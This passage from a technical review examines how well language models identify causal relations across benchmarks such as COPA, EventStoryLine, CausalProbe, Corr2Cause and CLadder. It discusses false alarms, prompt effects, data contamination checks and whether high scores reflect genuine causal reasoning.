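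Adding "Let's think step by step", with no examples, lowered its EventStoryLine scores to 32.8% on causal pairs and 42.4% on the others. These scores add up to about 75%, whereas the scores from random "yes" and "no" answers would add up to about 100%. Most likely, many of the replies contained no usable answer.

ChatGPT's accuracy on HeadlineCause fell sharply, to 36.2%, when Chan and colleagues added three solved examples, two of them causal. The trials by Gao and colleagues suggest that this balance of examples was not the main reason. When they gave gpt-3.5-turbo causal and non-causal examples in the same two-to-one ratio, its accuracy hardly changed, though it fell by 20 points when most of the examples were non-causal. A long list of mostly non-causal examples did make text-davinci-003 less likely to answer "yes", but three examples are probably too few for their balance to matter much.

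The order of the examples does not explain the large drop on HeadlineCause well either. Gao and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the four training examples most similar to each question. Its accuracy was 35.1% with the causal examples first and 39.2% with the non-causal ones first, a difference much smaller than the drop.

The wording of the question matters much more. Adding "one-step" to the plain prompt for EventStoryLine, to rule out remote causes, cut text-davinci-003's false alarms from 32.3% to 8.3% and its hits from 74.4% to 44.4%. Accuracy rose to 84.4%, about what always answering "no" would have scored, but d′ rose only from 1.1 to 1.2. Asking whether one event would "lead to" the other raised hits to 88.3% and false alarms to 53.5%. When the prompt put the question in counterfactual terms, the model nearly always reported a causal link, whether or not the pair was causal (98.5%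 of causal pairs and 99.2% of non-causal ones).

On HeadlineCause, though, ChatGPT did reasonably well with the engineered wording until Gao and colleagues added the examples, so the wording may have contributed to the collapse but can't fully explain it. The particular examples are a more likely cause, especially the debatable pair about Indian tax officers, which could have led ChatGPT to accept a loose connection as causal. Gao and colleagues also used only one random set of examples for each setting, so some of the differences in their table may reflect which examples they drew. Running the HeadlineCause test with many different sets would show how much the choice of examples matters.

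### Two suggested reasons for the false alarms

Gao and colleagues suggest that *reporting bias* is one source of the over-attribution. People write that one event led to another, but seldom write that two events were unrelated. For example, few people would write that a man broke his toe and that the hole in his sock had nothing to do with it. A model's training text would therefore contain many causal pairs and few explicit statements that a link was absent.

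This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why text-davinci-002, which also learned from ordinary text, answered "yes" to only 7.6% of COPA's non-causal pairs and 4.8% of e-CARE's. The same model answered "yes" to 56.9% of the non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine, so how often it reported a causal link evidently depended on the kind of question. Perhaps two events in the same news sentence seem more closely related than two isolated statements.

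Their other suggested explanation is training on human feedback about a model's replies. On COPA and e-CARE, each new OpenAI model said "yes" more often than the one before. But the researchers say that human feedback was introduced between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Between those two models, false alarms rose on COPA and e-CARE but fell on all three collections of event pairs, for instance from 56.9% to 32.3% on EventStoryLine.

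According to Gao and colleagues, OpenAI made gpt-3.5-turbo by training text-davinci-003 further on conversations, and false alarms rose on all five datasets. This makes conversational training a more likely cause than human feedback in general, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to be sure what else changed.

The researchers also trained FLAN-T5-Large, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences from Anthropic. Before this training, the model said "yes" to 81.4% of the non-causal pairs in EventStoryLine. Afterwards it said "yes" to 98.5%, and it had lost what little ability it had to tell causal pairs from non-causal ones. In the preference data, "yes" appeared about twice as often as "no" in the preferred replies. The experiment shows that training on human feedback can make a model say "yes" more often. It is weak evidence about ChatGPT, because FLAN-T5-Large is much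 smaller, the data was different, and the training may simply have damaged a model that ended up saying "yes" to nearly everything.

### Newer tests of causal detection

Zhao and colleagues describe the opposite fault, "causal neglect", in some Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models often reply that there isn't enough information to infer a causal link, even when the text provides that information. The survey suggests that instruction training may have made them too cautious. If so, later training can make a model either more or less likely to infer a cause.

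But this is not true of all Qwen models. Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, found severe over-attribution on EventStoryLine in Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has only 1.5 billion parameters. In one sentence, a lawyer argues that the actress Lindsay Lohan should be allowed to stay at a treatment centre until a judge approves her placement. The model answered that the lawyer's argument had caused the approval, which had not happened yet.

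Zhao and Yan measure the problem with a "causal hallucination rate", the accuracy on causal pairs minus the accuracy on non-causal pairs. A model that always answers "yes" scores 100 points, while a perfect model and a coin toss both score 0. Because the rate reflects how readily a model answers "yes" and not how well it judges, they also report the average of the two accuracies.

A larger model wrote long explanations of its answers, and the small model rephrased, in its own style, the ones that reached the right answer. Fine-tuning the small model on these rephrased explanations reduced its hallucination rate from 83.5 to 6.3 points and raised its average accuracy from 53.0% to 66.0%. Its d′ doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, so it had learned to tell the pairs apart better as well as to say "yes" less often. Average accuracy was still 63.1% when the prompt included a false hint about each answer.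 For Llama 3.2 1B, the same treatment raised d′ only from about 0.6 to 0.7, so most of the change was in its threshold for saying "yes".

Zhao and Yan's table makes the small Qwen model look much better than GPT-4, which it lists with an average accuracy of 51.4%. That figure appears to be GPT-4's *overall* accuracy from Gao and colleagues' study, which depends heavily on the many non-causal pairs. GPT-4's two accuracies average 68.1%, slightly higher than the small model's average.

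Another way to reduce false alarms is to split the question into parts. *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* asks a model separately about the order of the events, whether the first was necessary for the second, and whether it was sufficient. It then combines the answers with those from three supporting tasks. The method reportedly raised precision by 9.3% and F1 by 6.2% over the next best method that needed no labelled training data.

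*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent test, asked 13 open models whether texts from 12 datasets, including COPA, stated a causal relationship. The best model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, averaged 49.6%, while human annotators recognised 95% of the causal texts.

The low scores are hard to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 1.2% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 2.5%. A model would have to know the right answers to get a yes-or-no task wrong that consistently, so most of the low scores probably come from missing or unusable replies. Anuyah and colleagues report that the DeepSeek models often ran out of space before answering, although mainly in a separate task that required quoting the cause and effect.

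The definition of "causal" was also strict. A text counted only if it stated the link as a fact, so "Scientists believe X causes Y" was non-causal. Annotators labeled a text non-causal if they were in doubt. The prompt did explain that reported claims and hypotheticals don't count, which makes this standard fairer than HeadlineCause's, which was unexplained.

In Anuyah and colleagues' table, 12 of the 13 models did better on single sentences without causal words such as "causes" than on single sentences with them. The best model scored 66.0% without these words and 47.7% with them. Anuyah and colleagues nevertheless write that the models did best on single sentences with causal words. The lower scores on those sentences are probably due to the non-causal examples, which the researchers chose to contain causal words too, such as "The cause of the rash is unknown." A model that relied on these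 words would get such examples wrong.

Solved examples seem to do less harm when "no causal link" is not a possible answer. In *Automated classification of causal relations*, Magnifico (2025) had nine models sort 272 scientific sentences by whether they expressed a strong causal link, a weak one or a contrast between several. Giving the models one example of each type raised F1 for eight of the nine, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 0.69 to 0.84. The models could learn the unfamiliar categories from the examples, and a greater tendency to see causes could not produce false alarms.

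There seem to be no published results for the leading models of 2026 on the split COPA questions. The closest substitute is *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, in which eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated the same 210 pairs as people did. Each model rated every pair 30 times. For pairs that people considered very unlikely, the models' typical ratings were similarly low, so these models did not treat every event as a probable effect of the premise. They differed from people mainly on the uncertain pairs, where they seldom gave a rating near the middle of the scale. Raising the models' reasoning effort on a sample of 30 pairs made no significant difference to any typical rating.

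## Questions written from news the models had not seen

Researchers can split COPA's questions or mirror them, but a model may still score well because its training data included the originals. COPA has been public since 2011, and e-CARE's questions were based on statements in published text. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* introduced CausalProbe 2024 to avoid this problem, using questions about news published after the models' training data ended. Four models scored lower on it than on COPA or e-CARE. The researchers concluded that such models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and cannot derive it.

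### Searching the training text for COPA

The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the training text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large collections, counting a test question as present if all its parts appeared in the same document. By this measure, RedPajama, one of the four, contained all of COPA's test set. The method gives only an upper limit on contamination, because the parts could be scattered through a long document, and it doesn't check for the right answers. But a match for every question probably means that someone had put a copy of the test online.

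Model developers found much less overlap. Brown and colleagues found that 3 of 100 COPA development questions overlapped with GPT-3's training text, and *GLaM* (2021) reports the same number for a later Google model. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) reports 9 of 100. These checks looked for an unbroken run of words, typically at least eight, that appeared in both the question and the training text. Many of COPA's sentences are shorter than that, so the checks could miss a file that stores the premise and the alternatives separately.

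The overlapping questions made almost no difference to the scores. GPT-3 got 93.0% of the 100 questions right and 92.8% of the 97 without overlap. The model with nine overlapping questions scored 88.0% overall and 87.9% on the other 91.

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared scores in this way for 13 tests, including COPA, and two families of models, Llama 1 and Pythia. They estimated the benefit of contamination as:

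gain = accuracy on the whole test − accuracy on the uncontaminated questions

They found no significant gain from contamination for COPA. This is mildly reassuring, but COPA is small, so a modest gain would be hard to detect. The comparison also needs uncontaminated questions, and there might be none for a model trained on all of RedPajama. Both model families are now old, and Singh and colleagues found that larger models generally benefit more from contamination.

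Another approach is to change a question slightly and see whether the model still gets it right. *Hubble* (2025), which describes a set of models for studying memorisation, reports such a test with WinoGrande, where a model fills a blank with one of two choices. Training on the questions did not help the models answer minimally changed versions. If COPA works the same way, a model that had only memorised it should do badly on the mirrored questions of Balanced COPA. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a similar check on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Most of the six models tested were less accurate when the questions were reworded.

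Singh and colleagues did not include e-CARE. Models have very probably read many of the facts behind its questions, but this is a problem only if the test is meant to measure reasoning without background knowledge, and neither COPA nor e-CARE can measure that.

### How GPT-3.5 wrote the new questions

For CausalProbe 2024, the researchers downloaded BBC and *Guardian* articles published between 1 January and 29 April 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended earlier, between September 2021 for GPT-3.5 and August 2023 for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 wrote 3,461 questions from the articles for each of the benchmark's two versions.

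For the easy version, GPT-3.5 received an article and an example question and wrote a similar question. For the hard version, it summarised the article, listed cause-and-effect pairs from the summary, made up some false pairs, and turned the true and false pairs into multiple-choice questions. A third version, written by GPT-4o mini, has one to four right answers per question.

Each question comes with a few sentences of context. In one example, the context is that the mayor of Peterborough has admitted using ChatGPT to help write speeches, and that the city council is considering an AI strategy and ethical guidelines. The question is what resulted from the mayor's use of ChatGPT. The options are more public engagement with civic events, more efficient speechwriting (the official answer), an AI strategy, and ethical guidelines.

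The table shows the scores with a plain prompt. CausalNet is a set of questions that a language model generated for Ashwani and colleagues' study.

| Test | Options | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COPA | 2 | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | 2 | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | 3 | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe, easy | 4 | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
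| CausalProbe, hard | 4 | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

All four models are now far out of date. The researchers write that scores fall steadily as the text behind a test gets newer, but three of the four models did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, which is older. They suspect that CausalNet resembles ChatGPT's training data because ChatGPT wrote it. However, a version of ChatGPT's model also wrote CausalProbe's questions, though it based them on news articles.

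### Four options instead of two

In the published examples, CausalProbe's questions have four options, so guessing would get 25% right instead of 50%. Some of the drop from COPA and e-CARE must come from this alone. A common correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100%:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For Claude on the easy version, this is (0.758 − 0.25)/0.75, or 68%.

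| Test, corrected for chance | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| COPA | 50% | 87% | 90% | 98% |
| e-CARE | 37% | 56% | 63% | 72% |
| CausalNet | 51% | 79% | 85% | 90% |
| CausalProbe, easy | 49% | 62% | 64% | 68% |
| CausalProbe, hard | 42% | 54% | 56% | 59% |

Only Claude still does worse on the easy version than on e-CARE. On the hard version, Llama 2 still does better than on e-CARE, Llama 3 does about the same, and GPT-3.5 and Claude do worse. The drop from COPA remains large for every model except Llama 2.

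The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly among all the options. If a model can rule out two silly options first, its guesses are better than that, and the correction flatters its score on a four-option test. Signal detection theory offers a check that doesn't assume blind guessing. The right option wins if the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for each of the three wrong ones:

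P(right) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)³ dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With two options, Φ is raised to the power of 1 instead of 3. Each model's e-CARE score gives a d′, which predicts its score on an equally difficult test with four options. The predictions are 45% for Llama 2, 58% for Llama 3, 63% for GPT-3.5 and 71% for Claude. All four models scored above their predictions on the easy version, and all but Claude did so on the hard one.

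By this measure, the questions about unseen news were mostly no harder for the models than e-CARE's. Three of the models did score lower on the news questions than the 85% to 98% that the same calculation predicts from their COPA scores. But these three also did much worse on e-CARE than on COPA, and e-CARE is not about recent news.

### Difficulty, context and doubtful answers

The models scored five to seven points lower on the hard version than on the easy one, probably because of the false causes and effects that GPT-3.5 made up for the hard version. The difference can't be due to how recent the news was, because both versions came from the same articles.

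Seventeen volunteers with at least a master's degree also made mistakes on the hard version, averaging 87% on 20 of its questions. After correction for chance, people scored about the same on e-CARE (84%) and the hard version (83%), while Claude fell from 72% to 59%. The human figure for the hard version is rough because it comes from only 20 questions, but it suggests that the number of options doesn't fully explain Claude's drop.

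Some of the answers in the key are doubtful. In one question, the context is that a surge of interest in AI has led to more media coverage, and that some experts want more balanced reporting. Asked what the surge led to "in terms of media coverage", a reader would naturally say more coverage, but this isn't an option. The choices are more scrutiny by journalists, more balanced reporting, greater responsibility to report accurately, and better understanding among journalists. The paper prints this question twice, with different answers. The answer is the third option in one version and the second in the other, where the options are abbreviated.

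GPT-3.5 itself chose a different answer from the official one on 27% of the easy questions and 33% of the hard ones. It had the whole article when it wrote a question but only a short context when it answered, so it may have lacked information it needed. Some of the official answers it wrote may also have been bad.

To check the quality of the questions, 13 of the volunteers answered 260 of the hard ones, with three people per question. At least two of the three chose the official answer on 232 of them. Claude scored 73.3% on those 232, four points higher than on the full hard version, while Llama 2 scored 54.7%, slightly lower than its own score on the full version. The researchers reasonably conclude that faulty questions don't explain most of the models' mistakes.

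Longer text doesn't explain the low scores either, because the models did worse when the researchers removed the context. This counts somewhat against the idea that the models can only retrieve what they learned in training, since they evidently used information about events they had not met there.

On the version with several right answers, the models did badly when they had to find all the right answers and no others. When the researchers accepted any selection that contained no wrong option, GPT-3.5 scored about 75% and Claude about 85%. They take this as a sign that the models rarely see a causal link where there is none. But most of these questions have two or three right answers out of four, so a model that picked one option at random would be right 50% of the time on questions with two right answers and 75% of the time on those with three.

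A fairer test of freshness would apply the same procedure to older news. GPT-3.5 could write questions based on *Guardian* articles from early 2019, using the same prompts and the same number of options. Any remaining difference in scores between the older and newer questions would be much better evidence that familiarity matters.

### Retrieving causal knowledge and deriving it

Inspired by Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the researchers distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. Level 1 is fast and retrieves causal knowledge from the model's parameters and the context. Level 2 is slow and uses "sophisticated reasoning mechanisms" to deduce causal knowledge, including knowledge that is new to the model. They claim that current models can only do level 1 reasoning.

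CausalProbe is poorly suited to telling level 1 reasoning from level 2. If the context contains the answer, finding it there is level 1 by definition. If it doesn't, the model has to rely on general knowledge, as in the question about the mayor. The news about Peterborough was new in 2024, but ChatGPT was already known to speed up writing. The researchers concede in an appendix that the training data may have included similar events. A perfect score would therefore not have shown level 2 reasoning, and a low score doesn't rule it out.

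The researchers also give an example of a model failing on an imagined case. Asked what would result from turning railway stations into social hubs with various public services, the model answered that this would foster community engagement, make public transport more accessible and promote economic growth. The researchers call the point about public transport clearly irrelevant. That point is vague, but more people might well use a station that also had a clinic and a library, and community engagement is a sensible effect to predict.

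The researchers argue on theoretical grounds that a language model will have trouble with causal order, because it learns to predict each word from the words before it, and writers don't always mention causes before effects. The exception is a causal relation the model has already seen in many texts. Their example is a sentence about Jack, who learned a programming language at home because he could not go to school, which was closed because of the rain. The rain came first and the learning last, but they appear in the sentence in the opposite order.

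The first two steps are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Predicting words one at a time relies on a rule of probability that holds for any text:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

When a model predicts each word from the words before it, the earlier words can describe an effect and the later words its cause. To predict "rain" after "school, which was closed because of the", it helps to have learned that rain can close schools and that "because of" introduces a cause. Training on such sentences rewards a model for inferring causes from effects as well as effects from causes. The researchers acknowledge that models can infer the right relation after seeing it expressed in different ways.

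Their argument shows that predicting words well doesn't guarantee a grasp of causes. It also fits *ExpliCa*'s finding that models were influenced by which event a text mentioned first. But RoBERTa, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides, also made little use of causal direction on COPA, so the weakness isn't limited to next-word prediction.

If level 2 reasoning is slow, models might manage it when they reason in writing before answering. When the researchers asked for written reasoning, Claude's score on the hard version rose only from 69.2% to 70.1%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 67.1% to 66.7%. However, they limited the reasoning to 128 tokens, or about 100 words. Today's reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer, so this barely tested slow reasoning.

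The researchers also tested their own method, which adds general facts from a small database and a prompt that restates the model's goal. It raised scores on the hard version by 0.4 to 2.2 points. They call the improvement significant in the abstract, but later concede that the method "cannot significantly outperform the baselines".

In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, so such models can do more than retrieve what they have read. However, proving a theorem is a different task from working out why something happened.

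### A freshness check read backwards

The publication dates are good evidence that the models had not seen the articles. The researchers added a second check called Min-K% Prob, from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. The idea is that unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, while text from its training data contains fewer of them. The method takes the K% of words with the lowest probabilities and averages how surprising they are:

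surprise = −(1/E) × Σ log p(word | the words before it)

E is the number of words selected. For a 20-word passage with K = 20, the method selects the four least probable words. If their probabilities are 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and 1/1,000, the surprise is (2.3 + 4.6 + 6.9 + 6.9)/4, or about 5.2. A low value suggests that the text was in the training data.

These are the values for K = 20:

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
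|---|---:|---:|
| COPA | 10.57 | 12.21 |
| e-CARE | 11.20 | 12.98 |
| CausalNet | 8.84 | 9.45 |
| CausalProbe, easy | 7.27 | 7.29 |
| CausalProbe, hard | 7.86 | 7.77 |

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* treats smaller values as a sign of fresher text and concludes that CausalProbe is the freshest. This reading is backwards. Taken at face value, the figures mean that CausalProbe was more familiar to both Llama models than COPA or e-CARE. *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) follows the method's original interpretation, in which high values suggest that a model had not seen the text.

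The mistake probably comes from mixing two versions of a score that differ by a minus sign. In their main text, Shi and colleagues define the score without the minus sign, so a high score means the text was probably in the training data. In their appendix, they add the minus sign, so a high score means the text probably was not. The appendix on CausalProbe combines the formula without the minus sign with the rule for the version that has it.

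Given the dates, the models almost certainly had not seen CausalProbe, so the result shows that the method is unsuitable for comparing such different kinds of text. COPA's questions are a few short sentences, and it is hard to predict from a sentence about a shadow on the grass that the next will be about the sunrise. CausalProbe's questions are longer, use the smooth prose of a language model, and repeat words from the context, all of which makes the next word easier to predict.

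Min-K% Prob is not very accurate even on texts of the same kind. Shi and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia articles about events from before and after the models' training, and its average ROC AUC was 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. It did worse on shorter texts, and COPA's questions are very short. Singh and colleagues cite evidence that methods which don't search the training data are ineffective at detecting contamination. The values for COPA and e-CARE therefore don't indicate whether the two Llama models had memorised those datasets.

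### Tests since 2024

CausalProbe is now out of date. Its questions are public, and the training data of models released in 2026 very likely includes news from early 2024. Any test based on recent events has this problem, so researchers have to keep writing new questions or use invented events.

The SemEval-2026 competition used news from 2016 to 2025 and supplied the articles. Its scores can't be compared directly with those on CausalProbe, because the scoring was different and the older news could have been in the models' training data.

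Other recent tests have models work with data rather than answer questions about events. *CausalDS* (2026) tests the causal reasoning of AI agents that do data analysis. GPT-6 had pass rates of 96.1% and 90.4% in two sets of results, compared with 81.0% and 69.0% for GPT-5.5. In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), models including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra must run experiments to find out what causes what. Running experiments comes closer to level 2 than answering a multiple-choice question about the news, provided the model could not have looked up or guessed the causal relations.

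## Formal causal problems and the dispute over what understanding requires

COPA, e-CARE and HeadlineCause are about familiar kinds of event, so a model can often answer from general knowledge. Two tests from 2023, Corr2Cause and CLadder, require a model to derive a causal conclusion from stated facts, predict the effect of an intervention, or work out what would have happened if one thing had been different, which the first three tests do not. Researchers on both sides of the dispute over causal understanding cite such tests.

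### From correlations to a cause

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, which has over 200,000 items. Each item lists the correlations among two to six variables and proposes a causal conclusion. The model has to say whether the conclusion follows.

One small item describes a closed system of three variables, meaning that no hidden variable influences them. A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The proposed conclusion is that A directly causes C. A standard method called the PC algorithm solves it like this:

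1. Link every pair of variables: A–B, A–C and B–C.
2. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. This removes A–B and leaves A–C–B.
3. Try each possible direction for the remaining links. In A → C → B and B → C → A, one outer variable affects the other through C, so A and B would correlate. In A ← C → B, they would correlate because they share a cause. Only in A → C ← B do they stay independent.
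4. Check the conclusion. A directly causes C in the only arrangement that fits, so the conclusion is valid.

This assumes that A and B are not independent by coincidence, because two opposite effects happen to cancel out exactly.

In one item, A and B are the only variables, and the only given fact is that they correlate. It does not follow that A causes B, because B could equally cause A. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 turn this item into a story about ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance. GPT-4 correctly judged the conclusion invalid, reasoning that hot weather might cause both. That reasoning is sensible in real life but wrong here, because the story still described a closed system of two variables, which rules out the weather.

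Only about 15% of the test items have valid conclusions, so always answering "no" would be 84.8% accurate. GPT-4 was 64.6% accurate. Jin and colleagues mainly report F1, on which GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, compared with 20.4 for random guessing. But answering "yes" every time would score 26.4, only 2.7 points below GPT-4.

### What fine-tuned models had learned

Fine-tuning raised the scores greatly. The best model, a RoBERTa-large already trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, reached an F1 of 94.7. Jin and colleagues then altered the test items in two ways that should not affect the answers. They reworded the conclusions, for instance from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and renamed the variables from A, B and C to Z, Y and X.

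| Fine-tuned model | Original F1 | Reworded | Renamed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa-large | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 65.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |

The models had evidently relied on the wording and the variable letters. In the original data, phrases such as "a cause for" and "for D" were disproportionately common in invalid conclusions, so a model could learn to answer "no" when they appeared.

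RoBERTa had learned more than these cues, though, because its F1 stayed far above the 26.4 that always answering "yes" would score. After the renaming, it mainly failed on indirect causes and indirect effects, where its F1 fell from over 93 to 45 and 29 respectively. It stayed above 70 on the other four kinds of conclusion. Some of the rewording may also have changed the meaning slightly. For example, the new phrase "together cause" could suggest that two variables have an effect only in combination.

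### Reasoning models on Corr2Cause

Reasoning models did much better without fine-tuning. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 with a prompt that named the PC algorithm and listed its main steps. It also tested giving each step its own prompt and passing the result to the next.

The table adds d′ for separating valid conclusions from invalid ones, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

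| Model or method | F1 | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always "no" | 0 | 84.8% | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 26.4 | 15.2% | 0 |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 29.1 | 64.6% | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 64.6 | 86.0% | 2.0 |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 66.3 | 90.1% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 79.8 | 93.3% | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 83.8 | 95.3% | 3.0 |

With one prompt, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones equally well, but DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate because it answered "yes" more often.

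The gain over GPT-4 is too large to dismiss, but GPT-4's prompt did not mention the algorithm. The newer scores show that a model can carry out a causal procedure when told which one to use, but they don't show whether it would have chosen that procedure itself.

The prompt may also explain a conflict between studies. Yu and colleagues report accuracies of 60.6% for o3-mini and 38.0% for DeepSeek-R1 on Corr2Cause, both far below the accuracy of always answering "no". The DeepSeek-R1 figure comes from just 100 items.

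Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar do not report scores on reworded or renamed items. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) tested both changes in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*. They led models through the PC algorithm one question at a time, which improved the results of all five models they tried, and the improvement held on both reworded and renamed items. This makes sense, because a model that follows explicit steps depends less on cues in the wording. The scores were still low, with an F1 below 50 for most of the models.

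### A CLadder question and its numbers

Zhijing Jin was also the first author of CLadder, a set of 10,112 yes-or-no questions spread over Pearl's three levels. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each question as a causal graph (a diagram with arrows from causes to effects) paired with a query about it. A program computes the answer, and a template turns the problem into ordinary language.

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2025) reproduces a question about students at elite institutions. Talent and hard work both affect admission, and their correlation among admitted students is −0.66. Does talent affect how hard these students work?

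The answer is "no", because admission can create the correlation. Suppose 34% of 10,000 applicants are talented and 34% are hard-working, the two traits are unrelated, and the institution admits everyone who has at least one of them.

| Applicants | Hard-working | Not hard-working |
|---|---:|---:|
| Talented | 1,156 admitted | 2,244 admitted |
| Not talented | 2,244 admitted | 4,356 rejected |

Only 34% of the talented students who get in are hard-working, whereas all of the untalented ones are, because they could not have got in otherwise. Among admitted students, the correlation between talent and hard work is −0.66, even though talent has no effect on effort. The causal graph has the same shape as the one in the Corr2Cause item, with two independent causes of one effect.

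A small version of DeepSeek-R1 first answered "yes" and cited the correlation of −0.66 as its reason. It changed its answer after Qwen3 pointed out that the correlation arose because only admitted students had been selected.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Other CLadder questions require a calculation. Vamosi and Forkert give the example of whether making students drink coffee before an exam would improve their results. Suppose that prepared students drink more coffee and that coffee slightly lowers everyone's chance of passing.

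| Students | Share of class | Drink coffee | Pass with coffee | Pass without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepared | 50% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Unprepared | 50% | 20% | 45% | 50% |

Of the students who drink coffee, 80% are prepared, so their pass rate is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 45%, or 77%. The rate for students who don't drink coffee is 58%. Coffee drinkers do better only because more of them are prepared.

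To predict an intervention, we have to keep the mix of students the same:

P(pass | do(coffee)) = Σ P(pass | coffee, preparation) × P(preparation)

This gives a pass rate of 65% (0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 45%) if everyone drinks coffee, and 70% if nobody does. Making students drink coffee would therefore lower the pass rate. A model that answered "yes" because coffee drinkers do better would be answering a question about an intervention with an association, a mistake that *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) calls "rung collapse".

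Even these figures are not enough to answer every counterfactual question, such as whether Bob, an unprepared student who drank coffee and passed, would have passed without it. Perhaps all of the 45% who pass with coffee would also pass without it, or perhaps none of them would and a different 50% would pass instead. Both possibilities fit the table, so the answer depends on how coffee affects individual students. Some CLadder questions avoid this difficulty by using rules with no element of chance.

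GPT-4's original score was 62.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Later models have done much better.

| Model | Overall | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 62.0% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4, guided through causal steps | 70.4% | 83.4% | 67.5% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 78.0% | 90.7% | 77.3% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 84.2% | 93.8% | 89.8% | 71.5% |
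| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | – | – | – |

Vamosi and Forkert tested the two 32-billion-parameter models with guided prompts in 2025. When the models debated the questions they disagreed on, Qwen3's score rose to 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1's to 87.5%. Most of the remaining mistakes were on counterfactual questions.

The GPT-5 scores come from *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026), which used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. There seem to be no published CLadder scores for the leading models of late 2026.

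### Whether CLadder requires causal reasoning

Clarke and colleagues do not believe these scores show formal causal reasoning. They trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as question length, the first few probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". It answered 86.8% of the questions correctly.

It could do this because CLadder's program produces predictable questions. For questions about the effects of interventions, one can nearly always get the right answer by comparing the first two probabilities and noting whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This shortcut would fail on my coffee example if the question began with the observed pass rates, but CLadder evidently seldom contains such reversals. Questions like the one about talent are easier still. The program prints the correlation but never uses it, and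 the answer is always "no" if the question is whether one thing affects the other and "yes" if it is whether one does *not* affect the other.

CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned these patterns in training. Clarke and colleagues showed that models can learn them quickly. They fine-tuned four open models that initially scored between 52% and 64%, and all four scored over 80% after 2,000 solved questions and over 94% after 16,000.

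The accuracy of five recent models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points when the description of the causal graph and the background conditions was removed from the questions. With some or all of the probabilities missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

These results are less damaging than they look because the questions used meaningful names, which often let a model guess the missing graph. Given the names talent, hard work and admission, for example, a reader can guess which way the arrows point. Some questions, including the one about talent, can also be answered without the numbers. The experiment shows that a high CLadder score doesn't require a full formal derivation, but it doesn't show that the models never perform one.

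However, the surface features that Clarke and colleagues identified cannot explain GPT-5.5's score on counterfactual questions with fixed rules. The random forest scored 48.6% on these questions, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%. GPT-5.5 might have learned subtler patterns, but it scored only 70.1% without reasoning. Such a large gain from working through the problem in writing would be surprising if the model were only recognising a familiar template.

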